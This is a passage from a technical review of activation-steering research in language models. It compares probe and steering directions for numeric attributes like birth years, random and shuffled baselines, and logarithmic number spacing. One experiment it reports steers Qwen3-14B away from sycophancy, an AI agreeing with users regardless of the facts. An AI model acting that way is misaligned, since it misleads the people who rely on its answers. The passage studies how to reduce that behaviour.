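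They compared three ways to find v:

- **Ordinary least squares** is a linear probe with no restriction on its weights.
- **Ridge regression** is a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights. They tried about a dozen penalties and kept the one that worked best in the swap test.
- **Distributed alignment search** ignores prediction altogether and adjusts v by trial until the swaps have the desired effect.

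The R² values below follow from their squared errors. The last column gives the typical distance, in decades, between the model's expected decade and the second person's.

| Direction | R², people used in the fit | R², other people | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | – | 3.7 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.93 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.31 | – | 2.5 |

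Pushing activations along the direction with the best fit has no effect on the answer, while the direction with the worst fit has the largest effect. Testing on new people would have revealed the problem with the best-fitting probe in this experiment, because its R² drops from 0.93 to 0.62. But a good fit on new data doesn't guarantee an effect either. In a small artificial model that Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues also tested, the unrestricted probe predicted new cases better than the ridge probe and still had practically no effect.

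Their explanation starts from the formula for the weight that a probe puts on each principal component of the activations:

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance of the component with the target, var is its variance and n is the number of people. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0001. Chance alone would produce about that second covariance among 8,000 people if the target has variance 1. With λ = 0, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the probe points mostly towards the second component, which has nothing to do with birth years. With the chosen penalty of λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25 and the weights become 0.19 and 0.00008, so the second component has almost no effect on the probe's direction.

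As λ grows in the formula, var matters less and the weights become proportional to the covariances, as they are in the first PLS vector. PLS therefore avoids the failure of the unrestricted probe. But the swaps worked best at an intermediate penalty and worse at higher ones, so the first PLS vector is probably not the best direction for changing birth years either. Popper's answers along component 1 are consistent with this, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

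Even the best direction reduced the error only from 3.7 to 2.5 decades. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues edited a single layer and a single token, so self-repair may explain some of the remaining error. Heinzerling and Inui pushed along one component at a time. They suspect that these edits were too simple and that editing several components at once might give more precise control.

Reading and steering agree much better for concepts that are either present or absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of two-valued concepts and found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between how well a linear readout works and how far steering shifts the probability of the target word. Including concepts that no linear readout can find could inflate the correlation, because they hardly respond to steering, but it stayed above 0.8 without them in models of 7 and 8 billion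 parameters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 behaviours of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable where the activations for the two possible answers lay further apart along the steering direction.

These results make elevation look more like an exception than the rule, but they measure an easier task. A two-valued concept only has to switch from one value to the other, while a numeric attribute has to pass through many values in the right order. Six attributes are also too few to establish a general relationship either way.

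### Later experiments

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all small and old by late-2026 standards. No one appears to have steered several numeric attributes in a newer model and measured the effect on the number it outputs. The closest follow-up, by Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues, again uses Llama 2 7B. They also mention that Modell (2026) steered years in the same model along a curve instead of a straight line.

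Related experiments suggest that graded quantities can also be steered in models outside the Llama 2 generation. *Don't Ask* (2026) had Llama and Gemma models give numeric ratings of their own state, such as their wellbeing, during a conversation. Steering along a linear probe for the concept moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The output is a number, as with Popper, but it has no correct value, and the experiment used only three edit weights, so it provides little evidence about monotone control over a wide range.

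In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another. They edited vectors towards chosen values of this bias, and the model's preference between the structures shifted accordingly. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a Qwen model used a single linear direction to compare numbers, even though its activations for the numbers lie on a curve. Both experiments support the idea that models compute with graded directions, but neither required the model to state a quantity.

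No published study seems to have pushed activations along a size direction and recorded the size the model then gives for an object. The nearest is *The Balloon Effect* (2026), which prompted Qwen3-4B with one of 28 animals and had it write three-digit numbers. Bigger and faster animals led to higher numbers. The study then built a size direction from "huge" minus "tiny" and a speed direction from "fast" minus "slow", and held the activations at a neutral value along both while the model wrote. The differences between the animals shrank, and the numbers no longer followed the animals' speed. Holding two random directions in the same way left the differences intact. So the size and speed directions together affect which numbers the model writes, but those numbers are not estimates of the animals' size.

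## Is the direction itself responsible for the change?

Heinzerling and Inui checked their regressions against shuffled numbers and random activations, but they report no steering test that pushes activations equally far in a random direction. Without that comparison, some of the change in the birth year Llama 2 13B gives for Popper could come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. Heinzerling and Inui did push along the directions of other attributes, but those directions may themselves encode "small" and "large", so they cannot replace random ones.

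### What a random direction rules out

A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model generates, sometimes in an orderly way. For small pushes, doubling α roughly doubles the change in next-token scores, and reversing the sign of α reverses the change. If a random v shifts the output toward later years when α is positive, it will shift it toward earlier years when α is negative, so the stated year will tend to rise with α. A ρ near 1 for one person along one vector therefore does not prove that the vector is related to birth years.

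However, the regression predicts which way the number will move along u, whereas nobody can tell in advance for a random vector. The average ρ in Llama 2 13B is positive for all nine attributes, which would happen once in 512 times if the sign of each average were a coin toss. This is fair evidence that the directions matter, but it is weaker than it looks because the nine results are not independent. Birth year, death year and the start of a person's working life tend to move together. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the components after seeing their effects.

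The sign doesn't measure the size of the effect. To judge that, the experimenter draws many random vectors, scales each to the length of u, repeats the steering and compares the scores. Suppose u has an average ρ of 0.84. Disturbance alone is a poor explanation if the random vectors score between −0.3 and 0.3, but a good one if several of them reach 0.8. Using more random vectors allows a stronger conclusion, because a direction no better than random has a 1/(B + 1) chance of outscoring all B of them, which is 9% for ten vectors and 0.3% for 320.

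Steering in a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from story events labelled "social". A random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. At the higher strength, the intended direction raised the rate by 34 points when steering towards social events and lowered it by 25 when steering away, both relative to the random direction. The experiment used only one random direction, so it gives little idea of what effects others would have.

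*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched models between Chinese and English, and found that random pushes also moved some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English. It recommends comparing a direction's effect with the model's background sensitivity rather than assuming that random pushes do nothing. A disturbed model could similarly default to common numbers when asked for a population. If it did so regardless of the sign of α, its answers would not rise steadily with α. A test of order therefore offers some protection against this kind of drift, unlike a test that only counts changed answers.

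### Comparing two people's birth years

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether positions along a birth-year direction also matter for questions such as "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?". El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and included a random baseline. For a question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", they left the first name alone and added αv/‖v‖, where v is the first PLS component, to the activation at the last token of the second name, separately at each layer. Because the model answers Yes or No, a changed answer cannot come merely from the edit making larger numbers more likely in the output.

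Their score is the share of questions whose answer changes:

EI = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x_i) ≠ f′(x_i)]

Here f(x_i) is the model's answer to question i without the push, f′(x_i) is its answer with the push, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise.

For birth and death years, pushes along the PLS component clearly flipped more answers than pushes along a random vector did. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers and then fell to zero. El-Shangiti and colleagues found a similar pattern for birth years in two other models. In Mistral 7B, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked around layers 3 and 12 and disappeared around layer 16 of 28. A push at the name can change the answer only while later tokens still read information from the name's position, so the relevant information has probably already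 moved to those tokens by the middle layers.

The score ignores the direction of the flip, which is a serious weakness. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so the correct answer to whether Ronaldo was born before Messi is Yes. Moving Messi's birth year earlier should change the answer to No, while moving it later should not change the answer. EI counts a flip in both cases.

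A push that controls the attribute perfectly can flip as many answers as one that completely confuses the model. Suppose the correct answer is Yes for half of the questions. Moving the second person in each question far into the future turns every answer into Yes, which flips half of them. Making the model guess at random also flips half. The random baseline makes confusion a less likely explanation but does not exclude it, because a push along v might confuse the model more than a random push does. Sorting the flips by the sign of α would have shown which explanation is right. The experiment shows that the direction influences comparisons, but not whether that influence is monotone.

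For latitude, the PLS component was only slightly better than the random vector. Llama 3 8B answered only 56% of the latitude questions correctly with the best of ten wordings, compared with about 75% for birth and death years. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the direction may not matter for latitude, possibly because the model's answers were nearly random.

This can happen when a model barely prefers Yes to No, because almost any push will then change its answer, which raises the random baseline. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, observed something similar when they steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions where a model gave different wrong answers when asked repeatedly, a random push raised the rate of "I don't know" by 1 to 9 percentage points, compared with 18 to 44 for the intended direction. Stronger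 random pushes affected these unstable answers far more than wrong answers that the model repeated.

But poor accuracy may not be the whole explanation. El-Shangiti and colleagues report an effect on birth year for Qwen2.5 7B, even though it got at most 58% of those comparisons right, hardly better than Llama on latitude. They also acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the choice of α and that they did not explore how.

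### A direction for the size of numbers

Cacioli used ten random directions and a graded outcome, though he studied written numbers instead of facts about people or places. His direction is the weight vector of a ridge regression that predicts a number's logarithm from the model's activations. He fitted the regression on 26 numbers, in sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity".

The test he specified before collecting any data failed. The models had to compare numbers written in digits and were right more than 97% of the time, so a push had almost no room to change their answers. He then repeated the experiment with harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". This second test is exploratory because he designed it after the first one failed.

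Cacioli pushed the activations at four doses between 0.25 and 1.00 and measured the absolute change in the probability of the model's choice. The ratio in the table is this change divided by the average change for the ten random directions.

| | Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | Mistral 7B, layer 13 | Mistral 7B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a push | 78.6% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
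| Mean change in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Ratio to random directions | 4.07 | 1.22 | 2.85 | 2.29 |
| Response to larger doses | Steady | Flat | Steady | Flat |

At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, the push has about four times the effect of a random one. Cacioli also reports that the probability moved in the expected direction and changed steadily with the size of the push, which is evidence the flip score doesn't provide. But the effect is small, since a change of 2.8 percentage points would take a probability of 70% to 67.2%, which rarely changes an answer, whereas pushes along Popper's fifth component moved the model's answer for his birth year by more than a century.

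At layer 23, where the distances between activations follow a logarithmic scale most closely, the ratio is only 1.22. The paper reports the size of the effect there inconsistently, as 0.001 in the results table and 0.011 in the discussion, against 0.009 for random directions. The discussion's figures match the ratio of 1.22. If they are right, the layer is fairly sensitive to pushes, but a push along this direction has little more effect than a push along a random one. If the table is right, no push has much effect at that layer. Both versions support the conclusion that the clearest arrangement of numbers is not the one the model responds to when pushed along it.

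The ratio is not enough by itself. In the column for layer 22 of Mistral 7B, the ratio is 2.29, but the larger of the two changes it compares is only a tenth of a percentage point.

The failure at layer 23 could also be specific to one particular vector, like that of the unpenalised probe for birth decades. The regression has far more weights than numbers to fit, so the combinations of weights that fit all 26 numbers perfectly form a space of 4,071 dimensions, and ridge regression picks one with small weights. Cacioli's check on the first principal component suggests that the numbers do have a strong main axis, but he did not try several different directions.

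The push may also be applied too late in the model. Layer 23 is more than 70% of the way through, and the effects on birth-year comparisons in the same model had vanished by the halfway point. Cacioli acknowledges that adding a vector tests only whether one straight direction is enough to change the answer. Late layers could use the size of a number in some non-linear way that such a push does not affect.

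### Why beating a random direction is not enough

A random direction is a rather weak baseline for judging the effect of a steering direction u. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to u. Their cosine is typically about 1/√5120, or 0.014, so a random push of length 25 moves an activation by only about 0.35 along u. Most of the push goes into dimensions where real activations hardly vary and which the model may largely ignore.

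*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards performing a particular task and compared the task's vector with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the task's vector had an effect of 0.82, while the four comparison vectors scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's vector scored 0.54, above a random vector at 0.18 but below three non-random comparison vectors, which scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Similarly, a birth-year direction might beat every random vector because it makes all numbers larger, even if it contains nothing specific to birth years.

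A better opponent resembles the real direction in everything except the link to the concept. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three kinds of opponent. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. To obtain the direction, they took pairs of answers that differed in this respect, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. Steering along this direction moved their behaviour score by 4.23. They then tested 320 directions of each kind:

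| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions above 4.23 | Typical cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random within the first eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Average of the same differences with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The real direction has a much larger effect than ordinary random directions, but its advantage is much smaller over directions from the part of the space where activations vary most. Its advantage over the third kind of direction does not meet the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set.

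This failure is hard to interpret because some of the comparison directions are close to copies of the real one. If all the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, giving them random signs would always produce the same direction or its exact opposite. Something like this happened in the experiment, where the four directions that outperformed the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. The test is therefore strict partly because it compares the direction with near-copies of itself. Even so, a direction that made the model continue English text in French passed a similar set of comparisons in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model.

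Luo and colleagues also matched the directions by their side effects instead of their lengths. They took a set of neutral prompts and measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities there, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small push of size c along v, this side effect κ is approximately

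κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its activations. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the real direction and 1 for a random one. At equal length, the real direction disturbs the model four times as much, which gives it an unfair advantage if the score rewards any disturbance. Doubling the length of the random push makes the two side effects equal. What remains is a comparison of how far each direction moves the intended behaviour for the same amount of disturbance.

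The same ideas would be easy to apply to birth years. Heinzerling and Inui could have steered along the vectors from their shuffled regressions and compared the model's answers with those it gave when steered along the real vector. The two kinds of vector come from the same activations and the same regression method, and differ only in that the birth years were shuffled among people for one of them.

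The shuffled direction would also resemble the original less closely than in the sycophancy experiment. The typical cosine between the first PLS vector u and its shuffled counterpart is roughly the square root of the share of the activations' variance that lies along u. If that share were 4%, the cosine would be about 0.2, far above the 0.014 of an ordinary random direction but low enough for the comparison to be informative.

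*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports controls of this kind for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The real directions did substantially better than random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions with matched side effects on unrelated text. These results make it more plausible that a birth-year direction would also pass such controls, but a behaviour with two opposite answers is a simpler target than a year.

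### Choosing the strength and the layer

Controls do not help much if the experimenter doesn't know how large the pushes are relative to each other. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited steering in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For a concept such as Paris, they averaged the activations for sentences about it and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. They then added the resulting vector while the model completed neutral prompts and measured how much more likely words like "Paris" became relative to words like "Tokyo".

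With a fixed coefficient, larger models in the Qwen3 series seemed easier to steer. But the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations it was added to, depending on the model. The same coefficient therefore pushed one model more than twice as hard as another. Wu and colleagues instead set each push to a fixed fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖

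Here h is the activation and d is the concept vector. If h has length 40 and c is 0.25, the push has length 10, regardless of d's original length.

They also chose the layer and strength on some of the 24 concepts and tested them on the others, so that the choice could not exploit luck in the test data. A concept passed only if its own direction favoured its words, the paired concept's direction had the opposite effect, and random directions did neither. In the five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed, whereas the share varied erratically between 25% and 88% when the layer and strength were picked by hand. With the new procedure, the apparent growth with model size was no longer significant, although a moderate upward trend remains possible. Steering also had a significant effect in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more.

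As c increased, the effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then declined because strong pushes damaged the model's output in general. Wu and colleagues call this an inverted U.

The audit recorded single neurons while each model read numbers from 1 to 40. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated with the size of the number, at between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out data. This is evidence only about how the models read numbers, because the audit did not steer any. For concepts, fixing the most selective neuron at a high value damaged the output without producing the concept, while steering along a direction spread over many neurons did produce it.

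For birth years, Heinzerling and Inui scaled their pushes to the spread of the entities along each vector, and this spread may be a different fraction of the activation's length in each model. Llama 2 13B could have scored higher than Llama 2 7B because of how the two models represent numbers or because of how hard the experimenters pushed them.

The inverted U has a counterpart for numbers. A stated year might follow α up to some strength and then become erratic, as Popper's does for large downward pushes along the first component. A single ρ over the whole range doesn't show where this happens. It would be more useful to report the range of α over which the order holds and to check that the model still works normally. Raj does such a check by choosing the strongest pushes that keep the estimated loss on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit. With a limit of one percentage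 point, only 37.5% of the chosen pushes still had both a real effect and an acceptable loss on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

Heinzerling and Inui tuned the layer and tokens only on birth years in Llama 2 7B, which can hardly have inflated the scores for elevation in Llama 2 13B. Choosing the layer and tokens on separate data therefore matters less for their main results.

For a number, the natural reversal test is to change the sign of α. In the sycophancy experiment, the opposite push changed the score by −3.90, nearly the same size as the original change of 4.23. Popper's second component fails this test because upward pushes raise the year but downward pushes have no effect on it.

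The best layer for steering concepts differs from the best layer for steering numbers. In the audit, the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters all responded best to concept steering at about 80% of their depth, where editing the activations at a name has little or no effect on the birth year the model gives. This is probably because steering towards "Paris" can directly change the words the model is about to produce, while an edit at Popper's name has to happen before the model uses those activations to process later tokens.

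### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Even with the right strength and layer, a direction that reads a quantity well may be the wrong one to push along. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested this by varying the direction gradually between two extremes. They used two-valued concepts: whether an answer is true, and whether a review is positive. One extreme is the mean difference Δμ, the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. The other extreme adjusts this difference for how the activations vary within each class, so as to separate the classes as cleanly as possible. In between lie the directions

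w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the mixture. A small λ gives a direction suited to reading, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference.

In the earlier example, the first coordinate is date plus fame and the second is fame. If early and late are the two classes, w_λ points along (1 + λ, −1). Adding this vector raises the date by λ + 2 and lowers fame by 1.

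| λ | Vector added | Change in date | Change in fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | +3 | −1 |
| 8 | (9, −1) | +10 | −1 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the vector is the perfect probe, and steering with it causes an unwanted change in fame. As λ grows, this unwanted change shrinks relative to the wanted one.

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared all directions with the side effect on neutral text held equal. Reading worked best when λ was close to τ, the average variance per coordinate within the classes. At that setting, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was between 10 and 316 times τ. Across ten depths, they found the same separation between the best λ for reading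 and the best λ for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Using the wrong direction weakened steering by varying amounts. For truthfulness, pushing along the best direction for reading had only 21% to 64% of the effect of pushing along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. Much of this advantage came from using different texts for reading and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

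Probes sometimes steer better than mean differences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions. A mean difference separated the cases best, but steering along it raised the target score only from 0.13 to 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised the score to 0.53. This reverses the usual result, in which probes read better and mean differences steer better, but in both cases the best direction for reading is not the best one for steering.

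These experiments involve no numeric attributes, but they are mathematically related to PLS. When the target has only two values, the first PLS vector, Xᵀy, is proportional to the mean difference. For birth years, the first PLS vector is therefore the natural counterpart of the mean difference. Adding components moves the combined regression towards the best direction for reading the birth year. A low R² for the first component is therefore no reason to avoid steering with it, and the full regression, with an R² of 0.91, is not automatically a better choice. This fits the birth-decade experiment by Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues, in which an intermediate penalty worked best.

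## Why does the number move in jumps, and would a curved path do better?

Equal pushes along a direction rarely change the answer by equal amounts. Popper's stated birth year stays at 1902 for several edit weights and then skips whole decades, and two small upward pushes raise Zittau's stated population from that of a town to that of China. Setting an attribute to a chosen value requires knowing what causes these plateaus and jumps. They may arise when the model turns its activations into digits and words. They may also reflect how the activations space out small and large numbers, or arise because a push follows a straight line while natural activations lie along a curve.

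### Digits, number words and familiar figures

Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the way numbers are split into tokens contributes to the jumps, along with common figures, but they left the question for later work. Such output habits could plausibly cause jumps because a push can change the scores of all possible answers smoothly while the model outputs only one. Suppose the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, and three candidates score as follows.

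| Candidate | Score at edit weight α | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 million | 1 + 10α | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4 + 20α | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The answer stays at 40,000 until α passes 0.1 and then becomes 1.3 billion. One million is never the answer, because by the time its score reaches that of 40,000, 1.3 billion already scores much higher. If one million were more familiar and its score started at 5.5, it would be the answer for α between 0.05 and 0.15. Familiar figures can therefore be the answer over wide ranges of α and keep the numbers between them from appearing.

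Llama 2 also writes numbers one digit at a time. The answers 12,000, 10 million and 1.3 billion all begin with a 1, so you can't tell the size from the first digit. The size depends on later tokens, and replacing "million" with "billion" multiplies the number by a thousand. In a year, changing the second digit from 9 to 8 moves the date back a century unless the last two digits increase to offset the change.

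Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found a related effect for numbers in the question. They had Mistral 7B add 5678 and 1234, and replaced the activation at one digit of 5678 with the activation at the same place in 9999. Replacing the 5 raised the answer from 6912 to 10912, while replacing the 8 raised it only to 6913. The model apparently handles each digit separately, so the effect of changing an activation depends heavily on which digit it changes.

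No one seems to have tested whether output habits explain the jumps in remembered attributes. One could record the probability of each plausible number at each edit weight, then average the numbers, weighted by probability. If the average rose smoothly while the stated number jumped, the jumps would come from the choice of a single answer. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues used such an average in their birth-decade experiment, but they did not increase a push step by step.

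### Equal steps, equal ratios

The spacing of the activations could matter too. Suppose a place's position along u is z = k·log₁₀N, where N is its population and k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in population then takes up the same distance k, and a push of length δ changes the population to N·10^(δ/k). With k = 10, a push of 0.8 multiplies every population by about 1.2:

| Place | Before | After one push | After two pushes | Added by the first push |
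|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 500 | 600 | 720 | 100 |
| Town | 25,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 | 5,000 |
| City | 4,000,000 | 4,800,000 | 5,760,000 | 800,000 |

The same push adds a hundred people to the village and 800,000 to the city. Logarithmic compression would explain why the changes are so large at the upper end of the scale, but it doesn't explain plateaus. It also doesn't explain lopsided responses like Zittau's, where the population rose by a far larger factor than it fell, since equal pushes up and down should multiply and divide the population by the same factor.

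Compression explains the jumps in birth years even less well. The logarithmic midpoint between 1900 and 2000 is 1949.4, less than a year from the ordinary midpoint, so the two scales nearly match over that range. Between 1 and 1,000, the logarithmic midpoint is about 32, while the ordinary midpoint is about 500. The jumps in Popper's birth year must therefore have another cause, unless the model represents years relative to a much more recent starting point.

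### The evidence for a logarithmic scale

The best evidence for compression comes from numerals that appear in the prompt. AlQuabeh and colleagues used their number-repeating prompts to test whether the activations for these numerals are evenly spaced. They took groups of numbers around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, projected the activations onto one dimension and measured the gaps between the groups' averages. They then fitted an index β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. β would be 10 if the activations were spaced like the numbers themselves, and 1 if they followed a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. A β below 1 means even stronger compression.

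As a control, they repeated the test with random letter strings of the same length as the numbers. In the table, ρ measures how well the first principal component (PCA) orders the numbers or strings.

| Model | ρ, numbers | ρ, letter strings | β for numbers, PCA | β for numbers, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
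| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

With PCA, every β is far closer to 1 than to 10. PLS, which distorts the spacing, gives a higher β in all six models. This matters for steering because Heinzerling and Inui found their directions with PLS. The PCA value for Llama 3.1 8B means little, because the numbers are barely in order along that component.

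Some of the other models may appear to use a logarithmic scale only because they register how many digits a number has, which is roughly its logarithm. In Pythia, letter strings line up by length almost as well as numbers line up by size, and the strings' β of 0.53 is nearly the same as the numbers' β. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large, the numbers are much better ordered than the strings, so length is a less likely explanation for those models.

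Cacioli largely avoids this problem in Llama 3 8B, where 25 of his 26 numbers are single tokens. He measured the distance between the activations for all 325 pairs of numbers and compared two formulas:

- **Linear:** distance = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|
- **Logarithmic:** distance = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|

Ignoring the constant a, 500 and 1,000 should be fifty times as far apart as 10 and 20 under the linear formula, and equally far apart under the logarithmic one. At the layers with the clearest pattern, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear formula. The logarithmic formula also fitted better at all 16 later layers in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The number of digits had a separate effect, which accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm.

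These fits describe distances between activations and don't prove that the model computes a logarithm. Cacioli points out that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar results. He also found that pushing the activations had little effect where the pattern was clearest.

Cacioli connects compression to how often numbers occur in text, as do Wu and colleagues. They argue that a system with limited precision should devote more of its range to numbers that occur more often. If the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each contain about a third of all mentions. Giving each range a third of the line produces a logarithmic scale.

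Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. Under the same simple rule, this would give the three ranges about 18%, 30% and 52% of the line, a milder compression than the nearly pure logarithm he found in the activations. The frequencies may explain why the models compress large numbers, but under this rule they don't explain why the compression is so strong. Cacioli also did not vary the frequencies, so his evidence is correlational.

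Evidence that models compress remembered attributes is much weaker. AlQuabeh and colleagues also computed β for their PLS projections of birth years and populations. For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.50, but they divided the people into only four groups, so the estimate is based on just three gaps between groups. They consider the result for populations unreliable because the activations follow the order of the populations too loosely.

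### Why linear probes and added vectors still work

The linear probes that Zhu and colleagues use predict log₂ of the number in all experiments. Such probes should work well if the scale is logarithmic, so there is little conflict between their result and a logarithmic scale. Cacioli treats it as an opposing result that needs reconciling, and the paper's title does seem to contradict a logarithmic scale, but "linearly" refers to the relation between the activation and the probe's prediction, not to the spacing of the numbers.

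The probes had high R² values on numbers with 2 to 10 digits, yet at every layer they predicted fewer than half of the numbers to within 1%. R² can be high despite these errors because the numbers span such a wide range. The dataset contains equally many numbers of each length, so log₂ of the numbers has a variance of about 74. A probe that was typically wrong by a factor of two would have a squared error of 1 on this scale and an R² of nearly 0.99, even though such an error can amount to billions for a ten-digit number.

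Zhu and colleagues also used the probe's weights for steering. They scaled the weight vector to length 2 and added it to Mistral 7B's activations while the model wrote the answer to a four-digit addition. When they did this at layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger number than without steering in 73% of cases, far more often than when they added the activation's own direction.

This is good evidence that adding a vector can raise a number, but not that it can finely control the size of the increase, because an increase of 1 and an increase of 5,000 both count as successes. The reported results cover only upward pushes of a single strength, so they cannot show whether the answer would rise evenly with the edit weight or in jumps.

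### Where a straight path goes wrong

Even with the right spacing, a straight push fails if the natural activations lie along a curve. Suppose three neurons respond most strongly to 10, 20 and 30, so the activation is (1, 0, 0) for 10, (0, 1, 0) for 20 and (0, 0, 1) for 30. A straight path from 10 to 30 passes through (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the neuron for 20 is inactive. If the model gives the number whose neuron is most active, the answer stays at 10 for the first half of the path and then jumps to 30. A path that follows the natural activations passes through (0, 1, 0), where the model answers 20.

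In all 17 language models they examined, Wu and colleagues found neurons whose activity peaks at an intermediate number. Many of these neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models responded similarly to a number in digits and in words, so they don't merely detect a particular token. The models also contain neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number, and a straight push is suitable for those. How much the path curves depends on the mix of these two kinds, which differed between model families.

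### Manifold steering

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path directly. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, and here it is the curve on which the activations for an ordered set of values lie. One of their tasks gives Alice's age and the number of years by which Bob is older, and asks for Bob's age. The method has five steps:

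1. Run Llama 3.1 8B on 909 such questions, with correct answers from 10 to 100, and record the activation at the last token of layer 28.
2. Keep the 64 principal components along which these activations vary most, and average the activations for each correct answer. This gives 91 points, one per age.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through all 91 points in order of age.
4. To move from one age to another, choose 50 evenly spaced positions between them on the curve.
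5. At each position, replace the 64 components of the model's activation with those of the point on the curve, let the model finish, and record the probability of every age.

The comparison path is a straight line from the average activation h₀ for the first age to the average h₁ for the second. Its points are h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), with t rising from 0 to 1, so following it means adding a growing multiple of one vector, h₁ − h₀.

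The probability moved steadily through neighbouring ages along the curve, but jumped between distant ages along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, tokens that were not ages sometimes became more likely than any single age. The output tokens can't easily explain the jumps, because Llama 3 models have a single token for each of these ages and the measurement covers the whole distribution, not only the top answer.

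To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the average output distributions for the 91 ages. They then calculated how far each steered distribution p lay from the nearest distribution q on that curve:

d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

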